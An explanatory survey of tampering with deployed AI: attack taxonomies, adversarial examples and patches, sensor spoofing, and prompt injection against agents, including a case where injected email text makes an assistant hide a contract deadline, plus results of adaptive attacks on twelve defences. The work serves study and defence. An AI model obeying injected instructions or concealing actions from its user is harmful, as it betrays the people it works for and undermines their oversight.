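# Adversarial tampering with deployed AI systems: attack classes, detection, and the limits of current defences

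## What counts as tampering with an AI system in use?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people make AI systems fail on purpose and how to prevent it. In 2004, researchers showed that deliberately altered inputs could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to do the same to neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

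A deployed AI system consists of a model in operational use and everything it works with: sensors, data feeds, software, hardware and operators. Tampering means deliberately changing the system's surroundings, inputs, data, model or software to make it behave wrongly. Taping a printed pattern to a road sign to confuse passing cars counts as tampering with their AI, even if the attacker never touches a car. Adding mislabelled pictures to the data a carmaker will use to train next year's model also counts, although nothing goes wrong until that model is on the road.

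### From scene to action

In a drone that recognises vehicles, for example, a camera turns light from the scene into numbers. A data feed carries these numbers to the model, which returns a box around part of the picture with a label and a confidence, such as "truck, 94%". Other software, or a person watching a screen, then decides what the drone does next. Running a finished model on new data is called inference. The model's internal numbers, its weights, stay fixed throughout.

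The weights come from training, which happens earlier and usually somewhere else. Developers collect pictures, and people label the vehicles in them. A training algorithm runs the model on the pictures many times, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model learns whatever regularities in the pictures reduce the error, rather than following a written rule for what a truck looks like. Some of these regularities mean nothing to a human observer, but an adversary can exploit them, a weakness that ordinary software does not have.

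In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme to test military AI by attacking it. The announcement uses the example of a drone of this kind, with several sensors and an object-detection model. Bastian's (2025) slides of the same title, which introduced the programme to contractors, mark eight points where an adversary could interfere with this kind of sensing and detection pipeline.

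Two of these points are in the scene the drone films. An adversary can arrange the surroundings so that the drone collects misleading footage, which later spoils the training data (point 1). An adversary can also mislead the model on the spot (point 8) with an adversarial patch or a trigger. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes a vision model to make errors. A trigger is a signal that activates a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model beforehand.

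The adversary can also manipulate the sensors directly (point 2) or corrupt the feed that carries their readings into storage (point 3). An adversary who breaks into the database can carry out poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from or looks up (point 4). One who reaches the model can alter it without touching the data (point 5). On the drone, an adversary can degrade the feed that supplies the model during inference (point 6). Point 7 differs from the others because the adversary changes nothing and only probes the model to learn how it works or to reconstruct its training data.

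Bastian sorts the means into physical, digital, cyber and electronic warfare, which uses electromagnetic energy against sensors and signals. DARPA describes military pipelines that take in sensor data, update the model and send the new version back out, so footage from one flight may change the recogniser used on later flights. An adversary who interferes with one flight may therefore cause a failure on a much later one. However, all eight points on the diagram are theoretical possibilities, and in the same announcement DARPA calls it an open question whether attacks that work under controlled conditions would work as well in practice.

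### What the attacker wants, can reach and knows

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability stops people from getting timely, reliable service. For example, poisoning could make the drone's recogniser so inaccurate that its crew switches it off, or an attack could make it take too long over each picture. An attack on integrity leaves the system running but makes it give the answers the attacker wants, such as "bus" for a truck. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information about the model or its training data. Only attacks on availability and integrity count as tampering, because a system can leak information and still behave exactly as it should.

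An attacker's capabilities are the parts of the system they can access or control. Evasion requires only control over the inputs during use. The attacker deliberately alters an input so that the unaltered model gets it wrong, and this input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning requires control over some of the training data, with or without control over the labels. A backdoor planted through data requires more, because the attacker must first poison the training set and later get the trigger in front of the sensor. Vassilev and colleagues also list control of the model's weights, control of the source code, and query access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers.

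A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure, weights and training data. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's inner workings and can at most query it. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its weights. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers use them mainly to learn how a system would perform against the strongest possible attacker. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. DARPA objects that earlier research often assumed full access without addressing how an enemy would obtain a military model's weights. The objection is fair, and a high success rate needs to be read alongside the access the attacker was assumed to have.

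The taxonomy divides AI systems by what they produce. Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers, as the drone's recogniser does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Poisoning threatens both, but language models have a further weakness because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence in a web page that the model reads can therefore work as a command. Text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's is called prompt injection. For this reason, the taxonomy lists control over the documents a model will read as a separate capability for generative AI. Generative AI also has a longer supply chain, because often one organisation collects the data, another trains the model and a third builds the product.

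The 2025 edition is due for replacement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft with the same title, keeps the division into stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes its focus as "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for super intelligence and agentic systems carry out tasks through software tools. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026.

### Theft, bad weather, hacking and misuse

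Stealing a model can help with later attacks, even though the theft itself does not make the model misbehave. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction as "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". A thief who has the weights can prepare a white-box attack in private. The same researchers report that queries alone cannot yield an exact copy, but an attacker may build a substitute that performs about as well, and adversarial examples made against one model often work against another. Stolen training data can also help, since some gray-box attacks require data similar to the original. DARPA counts the theft of a drone's model weights as part of an attack when the thief uses them to improve a later one.

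Distribution shift is a natural difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A recogniser trained on summer pictures may miss trucks in snow, and such gaps are routine on battlefields because conditions change quickly. Nobody intended the failure, so it is not tampering, even if it looks the same as an attack on the operator's screen. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, separate adversarial from non-adversarial robustness for this reason. They argue that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness against another. For example, a model that works in fog may still be fooled by an adversarial patch.

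Hacking is harder to classify because the attacker may not be targeting the AI. DARPA classifies attacks by their effect, so breaking into an autonomous vehicle to alter its steering by changing its model's weights is an attack on AI, but taking over the steering directly is not. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the weakness exploited. They cover attacks on the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. The two schemes conflict when an intruder uses a stolen password to replace the model file, because this changes the model but exploits a weakness in the platform. DARPA's approach is more useful to someone defending a deployed system, because the model fails however the intruder got in.

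A legitimate user can also misuse a system without tampering with it. A police officer who runs a sound face-recognition system on a former partner has abused it, but the system worked as its makers intended. Jailbreaking, or getting a language model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, is closer to tampering because a safeguard fails. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, to the generative side of their taxonomy to cover it. A jailbreak differs from the drone case because the person who wants the failure is the user, not someone working against the user. The techniques still overlap, and some of the best work on measuring attacks comes from jailbreaking research.

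### Reading the numbers

Suppose a test team flies the drone ten times and takes ten pictures of a truck on each flight. The recogniser finds the truck in all 100. The team then applies an attack to every picture, and the recogniser misses 40. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, is 40% per image. On one flight all ten pictures fail in a row and the drone loses the truck, while on the other nine it keeps up. Counted per whole system, the rate is 10%. If a single missed picture were enough to count the flight as a success for the attacker, and every flight had at least one, the rate would be 100%. (Some studies count per model instead, as the share of tested models that an attack defeats.)

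Each of these figures is correct, but they aren't comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published studies make such comparisons anyway. In one study, a new jailbreaking method scored 89% and an established method 31%, but the new method had 392 responses per request to pick from, while the established one had a single response. Over 392 independent tries, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

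Now the team adds a detector, a program that rates each picture for signs of tampering. The team runs it on the 100 altered pictures and 100 clean ones.

| Detector's rating | Altered pictures | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 1 |
| Medium | 20 | 4 |
| Low | 20 | 95 |

If the alarm sounds at medium or above, the detector catches 80 of the 100 altered pictures, a true-positive rate of 80%. It also wrongly flags 5 of the 100 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. If the alarm sounds only at "high", the true-positive rate falls to 60% and the false-positive rate to 1%. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all such settings in one score. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered picture gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. This detector scores about 0.89.

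Even with that performance, most alarms would be false on a real flight, because nearly every picture is clean. If one picture in 1,000 is altered, 100,000 pictures include 100 altered ones, and the detector, set to medium, catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean pictures, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 63 is real, so an operator would soon stop checking them.

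False positives can also distort the measured attack success rate, because a person or program has to judge whether each attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues express the measured rate as the judge's true-positive rate times the true success rate, plus its false-positive rate times the true failure rate. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two systems.

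### When the model fails and the system copes

In the made-up test, the model failed on 40% of pictures and the drone on 10% of flights. Real experiments have produced wider gaps. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the most effective published attacks on stop-sign recognition. They filmed the altered signs on a real road and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated self-driving car. The strongest attack fooled its detector in 71.2% of cases, and the five attacks tested averaged about 45%, but the car never ran the stop sign at any of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour. It always detected the sign before it had to brake, because the attacks were weak at the distances that mattered and software behind the detector tracks objects from one frame to the next.

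The earlier attackers had optimised for the wrong target. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in another simulated car. One version of the attack biased the recognition model but did not stop the car in any of ten runs, while another forced a full stop in up to half. Ten runs is a small number, and both teams worked in simulation, but the results suggest that a high success rate against the model is weak evidence of an effect on the system, and that a system that resists one attack may be vulnerable to a version built for it. Of the 63 studies of self-driving security in the survey *SoK* (2022), only 16 tested any effect on the driving itself.

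A system can also fail when its model's output is correct. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from interactions among a system's parts rather than from the model alone. A prospective contractor asked DARPA whether it would count as an attack on AI if the model's output stayed "correct" by some objective measure but disrupted operations through a weakness in the code that receives it. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA answers that it would, provided the attack has its intended operational effect. For example, the drone's recogniser might correctly name every vehicle in a crowded depot while the planning software behind it, written for a handful of vehicles, stalled. A test of the recogniser alone would not reveal the failure.

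## How can altered surroundings or inputs mislead an intact model?

An attacker who cannot modify a model can still change its inputs, which is called evasion. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, yet neural networks that had recognised the originals misclassified the altered versions. Many of these images also fooled networks with a different structure or networks trained on different photographs. This was harder to explain than the errors of a single network, because one network's quirks would not be expected to appear in another.

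### What counts as an adversarial example

To a model, a picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or three per pixel in colour). Call this list x and the correct label y. The attacker adds a second list, δ, which holds the change to each number. If a classifier f labels x correctly, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the whole change and ε is its limit. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent definition and adds a targeted version, in which the change must make the model return one particular wrong label.

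Attackers search for δ with the help of the loss, L, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to make L smaller. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to make L larger:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The size of a change can be measured in several ways, including the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the maximum norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the entire picture, although the two look quite different to a person. The limit ε is therefore only a stand-in for the real requirement that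 the correct label stay the same. If the attacker's changes turned a picture of a truck into a picture of a bus, a model that answered "bus" would be correct.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a very simple classifier labels greyscale pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It labels the picture "truck" if the total is above zero and "bus" if it is below. Suppose a picture of a truck scores +50.

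The attacker now darkens every pixel with a weight of +1 by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a weight of −1 by 0.01 (ignoring pixels already fully black or white). Each change is 1% of the brightness range and lowers the score by 0.01. Together the 10,000 changes lower it by 100, so the score falls from +50 to −50 and the answer becomes "bus". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 1. This is why a model can classify a grainy picture correctly and still misclassify one altered on purpose.

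*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first widely accepted explanation of why these attacks work, based on how small pixel changes add up in a linear classifier. If a picture has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and no pixel changes by more than ε, the classifier's score can move by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same. Deep networks are not linear classifiers, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this gives deep networks the same weakness.

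"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the idea that models are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, by computing changes to the input as if each network were linear. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A deep network got 89.4% of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Linearity also explains some of the mistakes that different models share. If wrong answers lie along a broad direction rather than in isolated pockets, two models with similar weights will fail in the same direction.

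Tanay and Griffin found gaps in this explanation. One is that the original score also grows with the number of pixels. Doubling the width and height of the truck picture gives the classifier 40,000 pixels to add up. The attacker can then move the score by 400, but the truck now scores +200, so the attacker is no better off. Tanay and Griffin confirmed this by enlarging pictures of handwritten digits to more than 50 times as many pixels. The changes needed to fool the model looked as strong as before.

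They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. It was trained on pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. The noise did not affect the trained model's answer, so the only way to change that answer was to turn the black half white, which would change a person's answer too. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a linear classifier has adversarial examples whenever the picture lies closer to the model's boundary between classes than to the true one. They can also exist when the picture lies farther from the model's boundary, if the two boundaries are at a large angle to each other. Linearity makes the model's boundary easy to cross, but it does not explain why that boundary is in the wrong place.

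Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can separate the training pictures well and still tilt until it runs very close to them, in directions where ordinary pictures hardly vary. They traced the worst cases to overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely, but they worked out the mathematics only for linear models. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves, for one artificial dataset, a bound that ties a model's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one. On that dataset, any model that makes even rare errors will misclassify some input close to a typical one. It is unclear how far this holds for photographs.

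### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. In the paper's definition, a feature g turns a picture x into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y × g(x) is above zero on average, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker who picks the worst allowed change δ for each picture can push the average of y × g(x + δ) below zero, so that the feature tends to point to the wrong label.

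To show that such features exist, they altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model gave it a different label, and recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so a model that relied on what people can recognise would consistently give wrong answers. The new model still scored 43.7%. It must have learned patterns from the tiny alterations that also hold in ordinary pictures.

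On this view, the model is using real evidence that people don't notice, and two models trained on similar data share mistakes because they pick up the same evidence. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this does not explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) studied the remainder, which they call adversarial bugs and which are blind spots of one particular trained model. When they applied mild random crops, rotations and colour shifts to ordinary adversarial examples, about 95% still produced the attacker's label. Among examples built not to fool other models, about 86% returned to the correct label. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the allowed change was very small, while larger changes mostly exploited non-robust features.

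Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how real non-robust features are. These are patterns that models use as evidence but that do not survive an attack. They trained models on these features in four ways, three of which do not use labels. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, compared with 79% for features that survive an attack. On a harder set of pictures, the figures were 13% and 67%. The non-robust patterns look more like shortcuts that suit training with labels than general facts about dogs and cats. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that they may not be meaningless to people, because many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

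More recent work looks inside the network. A layer that holds d numbers often has to represent more than d concepts, so it cannot give each concept a direction of its own. The directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If concept i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the network reads concept j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other concept i

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It stays small in ordinary pictures because few concepts are present at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many concepts whose interference adds up. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy classifier, with concepts in place of pixels. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks closely matched the ones this formula predicts. The share of attacks that also worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks'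 arrangements of concepts became more alike.

Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as enough to cause the weakness, but not as its only cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that it may be the main cause, but they could vary superposition directly only in toy models, and they write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. The explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the problem.

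### Attacking a model that nobody outside can inspect

The search for δ described above needs the model's weights, which an outsider rarely has. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attacks, which do not need the weights, into two kinds. The attacker either queries the target and learns from its answers, or prepares the attack on another model and relies on it also working on the target, which is called transfer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That may be easy with a commercial image-recognition service, but an enemy cannot submit test images to a military drone's recogniser, so transfer is the main option left against a closed system of this kind.

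Whether an attack built on one model also fools another depends on what the two models have in common. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on their relabelled pictures, and attacks from the original model most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from the hidden patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear one both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that attacks hardly carried over between models trained in different ways, and Crawford and colleagues' bugs, almost by definition, do not carry over. A black-box attacker therefore has to exploit patterns that many models learn, rather than rely on weaknesses specific to one.

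Keeping the weights secret only partly helps a defender, because an attacker can build a fairly similar substitute if the defender started from a public model or trained on public pictures.

### Patches, camouflage, decoys and false signals

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can seldom adjust every pixel. With an adversarial patch, they change one small region as much as they like, without trying to hide the change. Their limit is the part of the scene they can reach, rather than a small perturbation bound ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe two early cases. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid a face-recognition system or be identified as someone else. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs, which made a classifier misread the signs under a range of physical conditions.

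Adversarial camouflage spreads a pattern over the whole surface of an object, so that a camera on any side can see part of it. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) cites several designs that cover an entire vehicle. Unlike traditional camouflage, which hides an object from people by matching its background, adversarial camouflage is meant to make a model miss or mislabel the object, which can remain in plain view.

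A decoy is a false object that resembles a real one, such as an inflatable tank. Armies used decoys against human observers long before machine vision existed, and a good one may fool both a person and a model. It need not exploit any of the odd patterns described above. A model that labels an inflatable tank as a "tank" is wrong, but the label is reasonable given what the camera recorded.

Attackers can also send false signals to the sensors. They can shine light into a camera or project an image onto the scene. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, so an attacker with a laser can add false returns that look like an object. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves and has a similar weakness. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, and counterfeit signals can give it a false one. This attack, known as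 spoofing, need not fool any learned model, because a vehicle's software can work perfectly and still steer by the wrong position.

### What a physical attack must survive

A physical attack has to work in every picture the sensor takes of it, rather than in a single picture as a digital attack does. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and fine detail blurs with distance. Viewing angle, lighting and the limits of the camera further alter how the pattern appears. Researchers account for these changes by computing a pattern over many simulated views at once, but a pattern that works in all of them is harder to find. Vassilev and colleagues note that an object detector is harder to fool than a classifier, because it examines many overlapping regions of the picture at different scales and the attack has to succeed in all of them.

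An attack on a moving vehicle has to persist from frame to frame, because tracking software can fill in a missed frame or discard a brief false object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how errors spread from sensors to a vehicle's behaviour. They class an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames as only partly continuous. Such an attack can't directly mislead the software that predicts where other vehicles will go, but it can be enough to mislead the tracking software, which may then pass a steady false track to the prediction software. They are also cautious about false lidar signals, because an attacker can add only a limited number of points within a narrow angle and newer lidars include countermeasures. A phantom object right in front of a car, which would make it brake hard, remains difficult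 to create.

Using several sensors together makes the attacker's task even harder, because a printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't change the shape that lidar measures. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes two ways to combine sensors. In early fusion, the system merges the raw or lightly processed data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and the system then matches the results. Attackers can target the combining step in either design, but only a few of the 48 studies reviewed in the paper did so.

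Those few studies show that extra sensors are not a complete defence. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that Cao and colleagues made in 2021. Their shapes misled camera and lidar together, and they evaded every combined system tested. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues sent false signals to the lidar alone, with no access to the models' inner workings, and compromised all eight algorithms they tried, including some that also used a camera. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) criticises such research because many attacks assume white-box access or disturb only one sensor, and the black-box ones mostly target one particular way of combining sensors. Its own method designs whole objects using only the confidence scores that detectors return. The paper reports that these objects also misled other detectors and kept working from varied viewpoints.

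### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model uses to produce the answer. If the encoder misrepresents the picture, the language model works from false information. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) exploits this by attacking only the encoder, which takes less computation than attacking the whole model. The paper does not settle whether such attacks also work on other models.

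*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests whether pictures altered to mislead one of two open models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, also mislead the other. Encoders trained with the paper's method resisted these pictures better than encoders hardened in other ways.

Commercial models are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by giving them altered pictures through their ordinary web pages. All three described a panda as a dog, and described elephants when shown a pizza. These examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. All three developers now have newer models. The models also received the pictures as digital files, so the changes did not have to survive a printer, a lens or a moving vehicle.

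## How can text that a language model reads take control of it?

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes what should come next. When someone uses an assistant built on such a model, the surrounding software assembles this sequence from the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents, web pages or search results the task calls for. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has learned from examples how to treat them. Prompt injection exploits the fact that nothing in the model's construction prevents a sentence in a document from having the same effect as a sentence in the instructions.

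Database software had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's name straight into a database command, a visitor could type a command instead. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent, partly because users often want them to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps in a program's manual. Whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction then depends on what the user meant, which the model has to infer from the same sequence of text. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as saying that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate between genuine user instructions and manipulative commands" in the data they retrieve.

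### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI defines this as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's rules. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking because the user wants the safeguard to fail.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in material that the model will process for someone else. Google gives emails, documents and calendar invitations as examples, and web pages and code repositories can carry it too. The user is now the victim, and may never see the text. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's account, because anyone can send an email or publish a web page. (Text planted in a document store that the model searches is also a form of poisoning.)

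### What changes when the model can act

If a model can only write text, a successful injection produces a wrong or misleading answer, which the user may notice. An agent can also use software tools to send messages, change files or make payments, so an injection can cause harm before anyone reads the answer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains injected text that makes the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The attack needs no unusual permissions, because an email assistant can reasonably be allowed to mark messages as read. The assistant's log of actions would show what happened,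 but these logs are often too long and complicated for people to check.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, warns that injected instructions can take over agents that people use to check whether outside code is safe. It raises this concern about US intelligence and defence agencies, which are adopting such tools.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general attack program not tailored to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaking.

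In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose a better text. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online contest. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how efficiently. The table gives the share of test cases in which the automated attacks succeeded.

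| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for each |
| Extra instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
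| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

Adding instructions to the sequence is the defence that takes the fewest resources. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep it prominent. Both reduce usefulness only slightly, and fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. But the added words are part of the same sequence as the untrusted text, so they can't guarantee protection. Repeating the user's task does not help if the injected text is written to look like part of that task.

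Training can teach a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a retrieved document. Developers show the model many examples in which low-ranking text conflicts with high-ranking text and reward it for following the high-ranking text. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of attacks adapted to defeat it. Many of the attacks that beat trained models imitated a higher-ranking source. Training makes a model less likely to obey injected text, but it doesn't reliably stop these attacks because the model still has to work out the source from the text. Too much of this training may also make the model ignore instructions that the user does want it to follow, such as the steps in a manual.

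A filter is a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model and blocks anything suspicious. It is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections read like ordinary office messages, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Filters still stop careless attackers, so they are worth using as one layer of defence among several.

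Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions, they probably came from the data rather than the user. The second run roughly doubles the computation. Attacks beat MELON in 76% of cases even without knowledge of how it works, and in 95% with full knowledge.

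These were hard tests because the automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try, while someone who emails a stranger's assistant may learn nothing about what happened. But attackers could succeed without full feedback. The people in the contest had only limited information, yet together they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The defences also ran on different tests and different models, so the table cannot be used to rank them or to conclude from PIGuard's 71% that it is safer than Meta SecAlign.

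### Limiting what a misled agent can do

All twelve defences are meant to stop the model from being misled or to detect that it has been. Another approach is to accept that some injections will work and limit the damage they can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the software around it.

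Under a simple rule of this kind, an agent that has read text from an outsider needs the user's approval to send messages, delete files or run programs. A stricter design separates planning from reading. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. A second model, with no access to tools, then reads the untrusted text and can only fill in gaps in the plan. If the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, the plan might be to fetch the unread messages, summarise them and show the summary. Because the plan is set before either model reads the messages, injected text cannot add a step, such as marking a message as read.

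If the rules are right and the software enforces them correctly, this guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes. But it covers only actions, not the content of the answer. The injected text could still make the second model leave the deadline out of the summary, and the user would miss it.

An agent with a fixed plan also cannot carry out some useful requests, such as "do what the client asks in this email", because the steps depend on the untrusted text. Asking the user to approve each step restores some of that ability, but people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them. The design therefore suits narrow, predictable jobs better than the general-purpose assistants that developers most want to sell.

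### Public contests

Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier in August: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Large public contests have measured how insecure they are. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which participants attacked agents based on 22 models, both directly and indirectly. The agents had simulated tools, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

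A later contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file, and in most scenarios had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had described Gemini 2.5 as its most secure model family to date in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), but a developer's most secure model so far may still be less secure than its competitors' models.

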